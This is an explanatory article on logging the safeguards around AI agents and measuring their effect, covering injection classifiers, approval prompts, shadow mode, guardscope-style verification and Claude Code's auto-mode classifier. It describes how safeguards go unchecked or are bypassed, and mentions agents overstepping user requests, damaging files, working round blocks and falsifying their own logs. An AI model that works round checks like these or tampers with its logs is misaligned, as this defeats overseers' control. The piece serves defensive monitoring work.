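# Logging AI agent safeguards and measuring what each one contributes

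## Agents, their safeguards and the problem of credit

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A customer-service agent might look up an order, read the customer's email, issue a refund and add a note to the file, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. The harness also contains most of the protections, including filters on what the model reads, checks on the actions it proposes, requests for human approval, and limits on which files and networks it can reach. These protections are called safeguards, a term that covers any part of the harness or its surroundings meant to prevent, stop or correct a bad action.

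An agent often runs under several safeguards at once. When the agent behaves well, it is hard to tell which safeguard was responsible, or whether any was, since the model may never have attempted anything harmful.

### The loop, the trajectory and the score

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as the layer that couples four things to a model while a task runs: a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at one time; and control mechanisms that do not depend on the model following instructions. Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it. Benchmark builders also use the word for the software that runs their tests, which grades work afterwards instead of acting while the work is done.

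A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's steps on one task, including each action and its result. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a finite sequence of events, each with a type, a timestamp, a payload and a hash that links it to the previous event. These events include tool calls, shell commands and human approvals.

An outcome score reduces all of this to a single end-to-end result, usually success or failure. The agent's own report is a poor basis for that score. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a set of 1,750 trajectories in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found only 44% of its tasks resolved.

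### Where each safeguard acts

Guardrails screen text entering or leaving the model. They check inputs such as web pages and emails for hostile instructions, and check outputs for private data or forbidden content. *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* (2026) explains that guardrails are limited because they examine only text, and a clean, well-formed output can still describe a tool call that does serious damage.

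A runtime check tests the proposed action itself before it runs. Some checks are clerical (does the call contain every required field?) and some encode policy (is this refund under the limit?). In the design of *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check intercepts each proposed tool call and returns pass, block or corrective feedback, such as a note that a parameter is missing. The agent can then revise the call and try again. Once it has used up its retries, the system blocks the call for good and alerts a person. (The paper's own word for these checks is "guardrails"; usage in the field is loose.)

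Approval prompts hand the decision to someone outside the agent's loop. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the model's newly written code for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds one, pauses execution until approval arrives. Operators can make approval automatic, so a log entry that reads "approved" does not prove that a person reviewed the request.

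A sandbox limits what running code can access, whatever the model has decided. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examines a corpus of agent systems, of which 17% ran directly on the host machine with no isolation, 45% used a separate process and 31% used a container.

Verification and retry steps run after the agent acts. A verifier checks the actual result, for instance by running a test suite, and a retry repeats a failed step. Both catch bad results and raise the success rate on ordinary tasks, so the outcome score combines their effect with the model's own competence.

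Ng and colleagues sort safeguards by timing into preventive, detective, corrective and structural groups. Structural safeguards, such as sandboxes, remain in force regardless of how the model behaves.

### Four events that look alike

The claim that a safeguard "worked" could refer to any of four events:

1. An action or a piece of text reached the safeguard.
2. The safeguard fired, which means that it returned anything other than "pass".
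3. The harness enforced the verdict.
4. The outcome changed.

Only the last is a contribution. The others are preconditions, and each can hold without the next.

Toyoda, Leung and U observe in *guardscope* (2026) that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits, so its reach depends on its position. Enforcement failures are harder to notice. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that can stop an action from an advisory review that records a rejection while the action stays reachable. In one case from her own systems, scripts could bypass an approval queue because components were missing. In another case, a hook was supposed to demand a reproducible failure before any code changed, but it stopped enforcing that rule when a required program was absent. Both cases come from one engineer and do not show how common the fault is. Sometimes a verdict is deliberately separated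 from its enforcement, as in shadow mode, where a safeguard records its verdict and the harness does not act on it.

An agent can change its action in response to a safeguard without becoming safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a safeguard that forecasts the consequences of an agent's next action. They ran four models under three conditions: no forecasts, advisory forecasts that the agent could request and was free to ignore, and forecasts that could block an action and send it back for revision. In the advisory condition, on a benchmark of digital workflows, the agents consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of trajectories. The action changed in 88% to 95% of cases, and safety improved in 0% to 20%. These rates have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied together, but most of the changes clearly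 did not improve safety.

Enforcement helped more, but not in every case. On the same benchmark, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 2 to 10 points but lowered task completion for three of them. On a second benchmark, which used household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three, by 7 points for one and slightly for the other two.

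### What would have happened otherwise

A safeguard's contribution is the difference between what happened on a task and what would have happened on the same task without the safeguard. No log contains the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual.

A log entry can show that a check fired without showing whether it changed the outcome. For example, a check might reject a refund call because the order number is missing, and the harness might enforce that verdict. If the payment system would have rejected the same call, and the agent would have corrected it either way, the check contributed nothing to the outcome. If the payment system would have filled in a default and refunded the wrong customer, the check prevented that error, but the log entry would be the same.

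One way to approximate what would have happened without a safeguard is to run the same agent without it. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared a coding agent under a set of learned guardrails with the same agent lacking them, and counted a safety gain only where the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that occurred in the baseline. They found 129 gains and 32 adverse effects. Twenty-five of the adverse effects were losses of harmless work, six were abnormal behaviours that the baseline did not show, and one was both. A safeguard's contribution can therefore be negative, which a count of its firings would not show. Of the 129 gains, 29 also came with some loss of harmless work.

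Old recordings of unguarded runs are a weaker substitute because a block changes what the agent proposes next, so guarded and unguarded runs diverge from that step onwards. Ray argues in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) that, under this kind of feedback, records of unguarded runs may not be enough to determine how the guarded system trades wrongful blocks against missed dangers.

### An invented deployment

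The following deployment is invented, and later sections reuse its numbers. A retailer runs a customer-service agent on 10,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, or 200,000 calls in total. Of these, 50,000 return text that outsiders may have written, such as emails and web pages. Another 10,000 issue refunds through a payment tool, and 8,000 change a customer's record (called "write calls" here). Refunds fall under their own rule and do not go to an approver. The deployment has four safeguards.

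| Safeguard | Type | Evaluated | Fired | Fire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check (is the call well formed?) | Runtime check | 200,000 tool calls | 6,000 | 3% |
| Refund-limit rule | Runtime check | 10,000 refunds | 0 | 0% |
| Injection classifier | Guardrail | 50,000 tool results | 500 | 1% |
| Approval prompt | Approval prompt | 8,000 write calls | 8,000 | 100% |

A safeguard's fire rate is the number of times it fired divided by the number of times it could judge. The approval prompt counts as firing every time because it holds every write call until a person answers. The approvers allowed 7,760 of the 8,000 write calls (97%) and refused 240.

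None of these figures measures how much a safeguard contributed. The 6,000 malformed calls might have failed harmlessly anyway. The refund rule may work but have had nothing to block, or it may be broken. The 240 refusals prevented 240 mistakes only if every refused call would have been a mistake.

### True alarms, false alarms and base rates

The injection classifier is meant to detect prompt injection, which is text hidden in what the agent reads that contains instructions meant to redirect the agent. Suppose an audit correctly labels all 50,000 tool results and finds that 50 contained an injection. The classifier caught 40 of these and missed 10. It fired 500 times, so the other 460 firings were false alarms.

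Three rates describe this performance. Recall is the share of real injections caught (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless results that set off the alarm (460 of 49,950, or 0.92%). Precision is the share of alarms that are real (40 of 500, or 8%). An analyst who opens these alarms will find nothing wrong in 92 of every 100, even though the false positive rate is under 1%.

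The explanation lies in the base rate, the share of all inputs that are real injections, here 50 in 50,000 or 0.1%. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, harmless inputs outnumber injections so heavily that even a small f produces more false alarms than there are injections to detect. On a test set in which one input in ten is an injection, the same classifier's precision rises to about 91%.

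Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did the same calculation for injection detectors they had trained and tested. Their strongest detector has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 on held-out data. Its precision is 0.893 at 90 harmless inputs to 10 injections, and 0.070 at 999 to 1, the base rate of the invented retailer. The calculation applies error rates from a test set to a hypothetical traffic mix, so it shows how sensitive precision is to the base rate but not how common injections are in any real deployment.

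Detectors that judge whole sessions have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested one that ranks a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions are under attack, its precision at a threshold fixed in training is 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision also varies with the kind of harmless session, from 0.117 against ordinary ones alone to 0.039 against deliberately difficult ones. Reports of precision therefore need to state the base rate and describe the harmless sessions used.

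A safeguard that screens every tool result therefore needs to perform well at very low false positive rates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes this point by reporting detection at a false positive rate of 1%. Even 1% is high for the retailer, because a classifier that caught all 50 injections at that rate would have a precision of only about 9%.

The classifier can be worth using despite its low precision. If the harness withholds every flagged text, it intercepts 40 injections and wrongly withholds 460 messages. That is worthwhile for the retailer if a successful injection does more harm than wrongly withholding about 12 messages. But this calculation assumes that all 40 injections would have succeeded without the classifier, which precision does not measure. If the model would have ignored 30 of them, the classifier prevented ten bad outcomes, and the break-even figure rises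 to 46 messages.

### Three faults behind one good score

A dead safeguard cannot change any outcome, because nothing reaches it, it never fires, or the harness does not act on its verdict. A constantly firing safeguard fires so often that its firings carry little information. An over-constraining safeguard does more harm by blocking legitimate work than it prevents.

The retailer's refund rule could be dead, its approval prompt fires constantly by design, and its classifier might over-constrain, depending on the costs just described. Nearly all of the 10,000 tasks could end well under any combination of these faults. A dead refund rule does no visible damage while the model keeps proposing refunds under the limit. Approvers who accept everything get good results as long as most of the write calls are sound. A wrongly withheld email may add three steps to a task that still succeeds, or it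 may cause a failure that looks like the model's own. Only a score for each step would distinguish that failure from one the model caused.

Final results alone do not show how often an agent attempted harm. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% under one stress condition, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41% because checks in the environment stopped the rest. A model that attempted half as many violations in an environment with no checks would have produced the same 41%.

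Safeguards also overlap, so the credit each one deserves depends on which others are active. Suppose some of the 40 intercepted injections would have led the agent to propose a bad write call, which an approver would have refused. In those cases the classifier contributes nothing to the outcome while the approval prompt is in place, but a great deal once the retailer removes the prompt to save time. Ablation, which means switching a safeguard off and comparing results, can reveal this dependence if it includes switching off both safeguards together as well as each one alone.

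## What a safeguard log records, and whether it is complete

Every fire rate in the retailer's table depends on a count of how often the safeguard ran. Those counts come from a decision log, which holds one record for each item a safeguard had the chance to judge. A decision log can be incomplete because its records lack a field or because some actions leave no record. Missing records are the harder problem because nothing in the log shows that they are missing.

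### One decision, field by field

In the invented record below, the retailer's injection classifier has flagged a customer's email, and the harness has withheld the text from the model.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11 |
| Task and step | Task 4182, step 7 |
| Safeguard and version | Injection classifier 2.3, configuration c81e |
| Input | Hash of the email text |
| Status | Evaluated |
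| Score and threshold | 0.91, fires at 0.80 |
| Verdict | Block |
| Mode | Enforcing |
| Action enforced | Text withheld from the model |
| Latency | 45 milliseconds |
| Human response | Analyst, next day: harmless |
| Agent's next step | Step 8: asks the customer to paste the message again |

The task and step numbers identify where in the trajectory the safeguard made its decision. Without them, an analyst who counts 500 firings can't tell whether they came from 500 tasks or from 20 tasks in which the agent kept retrying.

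The version has to cover the safeguard's configuration as well as its software, because a new threshold or a reworded rule makes it a different safeguard. Celigo, whose platform connects business applications, splits this information between two logs. Its execution logs record what a guardrail decided, and its audit logs record who edited the guardrail and when. If a guardrail starts blocking more often, an analyst has to match timestamps across the two logs to find the edit. Including the version in every record makes this matching unnecessary.

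A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the input. The same text always gives the same hash, so the analyst can confirm which email the classifier read, or notice that it has flagged one newsletter 200 times, without storing the email. But nobody can read the email from its hash or use the hash to replay the email through the safeguard. A plain hash also protects short inputs poorly, because anyone can hash all million six-digit order numbers and look for a match. Hashing with a secret key prevents this.

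The status records whether the safeguard evaluated the input, skipped it, or failed while trying. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* describes a gateway between agents and models that rejects a request if it can't complete an evaluation. This failure is easy to misfile as a policy block because the caller gets a refusal either way. In Mend's guardrail library, a trace entry has the status "error" only if the guardrail itself crashed, and a block counts as a successful check.

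The score is worth keeping for passes too. With scores for all 50,000 tool results, the retailer can work out how many would have triggered the safeguard at a threshold of 0.70 or 0.95. If it kept scores for firings alone, it could do this only for thresholds above 0.80.

A safeguard log needs separate fields for the verdict and the enforced action because the same verdict can have different effects. One of Redpanda's guardrails masks personal data in a model's reply. A person using a chat client receives the masked reply, but an agent that makes the same request receives an error containing the masked text, and its runtime marks the turn as failed. If the guardrail intervenes after the reply has started streaming, the gateway can no longer return an error, so the agent receives the guardrail's message as part of an ordinary reply. Someone who later reads only the conversation could mistake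 that message for the model's own words.

Latency shows how much time the safeguard adds, and it helps explain skipped evaluations if the harness stops waiting for slow checks. The human response may be an approver's answer or, as here, a label that an analyst added later. For an approval, the record should include who answered, how long they took, and whether a setting supplied the answer automatically. The last field records what the agent did next. In the example, the block led to one extra message to the customer, and the analyst labelled it a false block, meaning that the safeguard stopped an authorised, harmless action.

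### Why the passes matter

The retailer's four safeguards made 268,000 evaluations and fired 14,500 times. Keeping only the firings, which are what an operator wants to read, would shrink the log by about 95%, but it would also remove the passes, which most rates that describe a safeguard need for their denominator.

Suppose the classifier's firings fall from 500 in one month to 250 in the next. Fewer customers may have written in, attackers may have lost interest, or the classifier may have stopped running on half of its inputs. A log that records only firings can't distinguish between these explanations. A full log might show that 50,000 tool results arrived, but the classifier evaluated only 25,000 because the harness skipped the rest after timeouts. The classifier would still be firing on 1% of the results it evaluated, but half of the traffic would be unscreened.

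Precision can still be calculated from a log that records only firings, because the denominator is the number of firings. Such a log lacks the count of all harmless results, which is needed for the false positive rate, and the 10 injections that the classifier missed, which are needed for recall. The refund-limit rule never fired, so its log would be empty, just as if nobody had installed the rule. Recording its 10,000 passes would show that the rule ran, but not why it never fired.

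A harness can store fewer records and still keep the denominators. It counts every evaluation and every skip, stores a full record of each firing, and stores a random 1 in 100 of the passes. For the classifier, that means 495 stored passes instead of 49,500, and the fire rate is still exact. But the sample is almost useless for finding missed injections. With ten misses among the 49,500 passes, the sample would contain 0.1 on average. An operator who wants to know what the classifier misses has to label far more passes or plant known injections.

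### Hooks, gateways and traces

Records come from several places, and each captures different information about the agent. A hook is a point in the harness's loop where extra code can run, for instance just before a tool call. That code can read the tool's name, its arguments and the session the call belongs to. A gateway is a server that relays requests between the harness and its models or tools, and it can read whatever passes through. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) considers a gateway a strong source for that traffic but not a complete record of the agent, because planning, retrieval and local tool work may never reach it. The operating system can log nearly everything a program does to files and networks. Toyoda and colleagues note, however, that its records do not identify the tool call behind an operation and that they include programs unrelated to the agent.

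These records can be joined only if each component attaches the same identifiers. The usual format is a trace, which covers one request or task and consists of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, and it carries the identifiers of its trace and of the span above it, called its parent. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* page describes two headers that an application can send to Cloudflare's gateway, one with the trace identifier and one with the parent span's identifier. These link the gateway's span to the application's trace. For its agent-tracing library, Microsoft recommends making a guardrail's span a child of the span for the operation it protects. The retailer's classifier span would then be a child of the span for step 7, as would the separate span of a second guardrail on the same text.

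OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for this kind of data, has not finished its naming rules for generative AI. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to these rules in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the attribute that identifies the model's provider. In June 2026 the project moved the rules out of its main collection, and the notice at the old address, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now points to a separate repository. According to Wang, that repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August. A query written for an old attribute name will silently miss records that use the new one, so a log should include the version of the rules its records follow.

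The rules also barely cover safeguards. One version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight standard operations, including chat, retrieval and running a tool, but none is a guardrail check. Wang's account of the newer repository adds planning, workflows, memory and a standard event for an evaluator's scores, but no guardrail check. Vendors use their own formats for these checks. Microsoft's guardrail span records the kind of content judged, the decision, the reason, the guardrail's name and any findings, with a category, severity and score for each finding. Mend uses its own attribute names. An operator who runs both products has to translate between the two formats before comparing fire rates.

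The spec's standard fields also omit information needed for legal purposes. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that they identify which build of an agent ran, which suits a developer, but not who authorised it to act or whether its constraints held. An auditor needs the last two, so the operator has to add them as custom fields.

Agent traces are becoming easier to collect. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October, as a public beta. Someone still has to write the instrumentation for software frameworks without built-in support. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes trials in which AI agents write much of it, a tool checks the resulting data against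 the naming rules, and engineers review the plan and the code. Data can follow every naming rule and still omit a safeguard that nobody instrumented.

Sampling can also distort the fire rate, because operators often keep only a fraction of their traces. If the tracing software decides which traces to keep as each one starts, no safeguard has fired yet, so the sample includes about the same share of firings and passes, and the estimated fire rate stays about right. If it decides at the end and keeps more of the interesting traces, such as those where a safeguard fired, the estimate is too high. For example, keeping all 500 of the classifier's firings and a tenth of its passes would give 500 firings in 5,450 records, or 9.2%, when the true rate is 1%. Storing the sampling rate with each record lets an analyst correct the estimate.

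### Shadow mode

Shadow mode lets an operator collect a safeguard's verdicts on live traffic before enforcing them. Redpanda calls its version "detect" and recommends it for trying out a change before blocking. Policies in Sysdig's agent-security product also start in an alert mode and move to enforcement when the team is ready, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*.

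A safeguard in shadow mode logs its verdicts without acting on them, so it prevents nothing. Running it this way measures its fire rate on real traffic without disrupting customers, and also its false positive rate if somebody labels the results. Every record has to include the mode, or an analyst will count shadow verdicts as blocks.

Shadow mode provides the best evidence for the first firing in each task. Suppose the retailer tests a lower refund limit in shadow mode and logs 300 firings across 200 tasks. The first firing in each task shows a refund that the new limit would have stopped. The other 100 firings came after the point where enforcement would have changed what happened next. After a first refusal, the agent might have asked for approval, split the refund in two or given up, and the shadow-mode log can't show which.

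An approval prompt is even harder to test in shadow mode, which can show how many requests would have gone to a person, but not what the person would have answered or how long the customer would have waited.

### What products record by default

Celigo's default setting produces a nearly usable record. For each guardrail evaluation, it logs the policy, whether the request passed or failed, any violation and its severity, and the action taken. Because it logs passes as well as failures, an operator can calculate a fire rate from the default log. The rule-by-rule reasoning and the full text of the request are available only in a detailed mode that is off by default.

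UiPath, which sells automation software, describes a narrower log in *Monitoring guardrails*. Its trace view records triggered guardrails, with the type of detection, its severity, where it applied and the action taken. The page does not mention checks that passed. A customer who wants to measure how often a guardrail fires can first run a few harmless tasks to see whether they leave any record.

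Redpanda records guardrail activity in a trace and an audit log. The trace covers both guardrails that Redpanda's gateway evaluates and those that Amazon Bedrock enforces as part of a model call. When the gateway evaluates a guardrail, the audit log names it and gives the result. When Bedrock enforces the guardrail, the audit log does not attribute the block to it, so an analyst who counted blocks from the audit log alone would not credit guardrails for the requests they blocked on Bedrock.

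Other products require more work from the operator. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit includes an engine, described in its *span reference*, that emits spans only after the operator turns on tracing. Cloudflare's gateway exports the model's name, token counts, cost, and the full prompt and response, but its list of exported attributes has no field for a guardrail's verdict.

### Checking the log against an independent record

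All of these records come from the safeguard or from software running alongside it. An action that never reaches the safeguard leaves no entry in the safeguard's log, so the log looks the same as if the action had never happened. Finding these missing entries requires a second record from a source that does not depend on the safeguard.

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to make that comparison. It replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, so every run contains the same actions. Meanwhile a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core that handles every program's access to files and networks, keeps its own record. guardscope then matches the two. It treats the safeguard's entries as claims and the kernel's record as the ground truth, and puts each action in one of three main classes:

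- checked, if a safeguard evaluated it (and either allowed or denied it)
- bypassed, if it took effect without any evaluation
- prevented, if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it

A further label, "indeterminate", covers actions for which the evidence is inconclusive. Each action carries an identifier that the safeguard has to copy into its log entry, so an invented entry would not match. If a run has no kernel sensor, guardscope labels all its results self-reported and unverified.

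Before measuring a run, guardscope tests whether the safeguard is ready. It sends one action that the policy must refuse, and starts measuring only after the safeguard has refused the action and the refusal has appeared in the log. Without this test, a safeguard that was still starting up would let early actions through, and readers would attribute those failures to its position instead of its timing. The test also fails if the policy is wrong, a check is disconnected or the log is broken.

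The retailer could do the same with little effort. Each morning, a script could request an over-limit refund on a test account and check that the request is both refused and logged. The retailer would then have a daily record of whether the refund rule fires when it should, even though the rule has never fired on real traffic.

guardscope also tests whether denials hold. A safeguard may log "denied" while the action goes ahead, perhaps because the refusal arrives too late. For each denial, guardscope searches the kernel's record for signs that the action took place, and it accepts the denial only if it finds none.

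The researchers ran eight arrangements of safeguards, using maintained products where an arrangement allowed them. In one that combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway, the safeguards evaluated 7 of the 15 actions, and the other 8 took effect without any evaluation. A product that works inside the kernel evaluated a different 7 of the 15, allowing 6 and denying 1. By addition, the two arrangements together would have covered 14 actions, but the researchers did not test that combination. In another arrangement, a network filter prevented 2 actions, which the kernel record confirmed. One arrangement gave identical counts on two harnesses, so its result does not depend on the quirks of a single harness.

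The researchers chose the 15 actions to exercise different parts of the system and did not sample them from real use, so a score of 7 out of 15 does not mean that these products miss half of what a deployed agent does. An agent that only makes ordinary tool calls might have nearly all of its actions checked. The researchers separately list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and the 15 test actions exercise only four of them. For the other 11 paths, the researchers analyzed the designs but did not measure anything.

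"Checked" means that an action crossed a point where a policy applied. The policy may still have allowed something harmful. One successful denial in the kernel is weak evidence that the product denies reliably. The kernel record also contains no message content, so guardscope has to infer what an operation meant from file paths, network addresses and process history.

Help Net Security reports Sysdig's claim that, in live use, about seven processes appear at the kernel level for every action in an agent's own log. This ratio is weak evidence of hidden activity, because the report does not describe the sample and one ordinary command can start several processes. Anyone comparing the two records therefore has to match them action by action, as guardscope does, before drawing conclusions from their totals.

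### Privacy, retention and tampering

A complete decision log would contain much of what customers have written to the retailer. If a guardrail looks for private data, logging its input copies that data into one more place. Most of the products above therefore leave content out unless the operator asks for it. Mend says it does this because many systems for storing traces are not safe for personal data. At Celigo, an owner or administrator must first consent to storing content for the whole environment, and the audit log records that decision. After that, anyone with management rights over a workflow can switch on detailed logging for it and read the results. Cloudflare's export, by contrast, lists prompts and responses among its standard attributes.

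Leaving content out of the log makes measurement harder, because nobody can tell from a hash whether an alarm was false. The retailer could keep the full text for the classifier's 500 firings and for its small sample of passes, delete it once analysts have labelled it, and keep the verdicts, scores and hashes for longer. Wang advises operators to decide, before they turn on content logging, which environments may record content, what to filter, where it may go, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it.

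The log also has to be protected from the people and programs it describes. Under Celigo's rules, anyone with the management rights to edit a guardrail can also delete stored run logs. One person could therefore loosen a guardrail and delete the records of what it then let through, although the audit log would still show the edit.

A common protection is to link each record to the one before it by a hash, as Ng and colleagues do for trajectories. If someone alters record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41, so anyone who checks the chain will find the change. Corrections and late labels, such as the analyst's verdict in the example, have to go in as new records that point back to the old ones. Someone who controls the whole log can still rebuild the chain from record 40 onwards or cut off its end, so the operator needs to store the latest hash somewhere that person can't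 reach. Checking the chain also can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works, mostly research papers on recording and checking what agents do, and found little reporting of traces that resist or reveal tampering. The selection grew out of 15 starting works and does not claim to be exhaustive, and systems may have protections that their papers leave out. An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, so the log should be kept out of the agent's reach. The vendor Sysdig claims that its product does this with a kernel-level record that a compromised agent cannot reach.

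### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and access to education. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be in this category, but the retailer's refund agent probably would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after sale and in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs controlled by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

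These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has since postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Some products keep their logs for less than six months. Celigo keeps them for 30 days by default and 180 days at most, which is at least a day too short. A deployer required to keep logs for six months would have to copy them elsewhere, and Celigo's logs are exported by manual download, one run at a time.

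Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs but mostly leaves their contents to the provider. It does not mention safeguards or specify whether a check that passed must be recorded. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data for searches that led to a match. An operator could meet that minimum without recording each search that found nothing, and would then be unable to calculate what share of searches raised an alarm.

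## Counts from deployed systems, and safeguards that fire constantly

Few operators publish figures from their safeguards, and most of those figures are totals without labels. The fullest set is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its approval prompt fired constantly by design. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required a person to approve every file write and shell command (an instruction that the operating system runs directly).

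### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference could come from the users, the commands or how the prompts were counted.

Both rates also leave out prompts that users had turned off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Many of the rules were very broad. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, because a Python program can do nearly whatever the user can.

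Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, while accepting that most of the commands were probably safe. The rate alone can't show how much each explanation contributes. The invented retailer's approvers also allowed 97% of requests, or 7,760 of 8,000. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 were harmful. Two very different teams of approvers could produce the same rate:

| | Careful team | Habitual team |
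|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 72 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Harmless requests refused | 168 of 7,920 | 238 of 7,920 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The careful team stops 90% of the harmful requests, while the habitual team refuses about 3% of all requests, whether harmful or not. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people approve harmless ones.

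Figures from OpenAI show that a reviewer can approve nearly every request and still be selective. The company's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions inside a sandbox and asks for approval when an action has to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second model that answers these requests in place of the user. The model approved 99.1% of real requests in OpenAI's internal traffic, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, and refused 90.3% of synthetic requests in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted.

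The 99.1% approval rate becomes 99.93% if the denominator includes actions that stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which denied 7. An approval rate therefore means little unless the operator states which actions it covers.

People approved requests reflexively before AI agents existed. Hospital staff and security analysts call a similar problem alarm fatigue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from 2010 to 2013 on permission screens and warnings. Few users paid attention to or understood the permissions they granted when installing software, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. A warning's effect depended heavily on its design.

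Some reviewers read the prompt and still can't tell what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents.

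### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model answers most of the requests a person used to answer. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

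In the design that Anthropic described in March, a proposed action passes through up to four steps:

1. File reads, searches and actions covered by a user's narrow allow rules run at once. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as the one for Python.
2. File edits inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier's first stage. This stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking.
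4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same input with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts a person for input.

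Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of data:

| Data | Size | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

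Adding the second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls. It also roughly tripled the misses on both sets of dangerous actions.

The 17% is based on very few cases. If it stands for 9 misses out of 52, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs, but the post does not explain it. All 52 actions are known only because an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

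The denominator of the 0.4% figure is unclear because the post does not state whether the 10,000 calls include those that steps 1 and 2 let through. If they do, the classifier wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the calls it judges.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier instruction as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a 128-prompt benchmark built around such cases, where the user's aim is clear but the permitted target or scope is not. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

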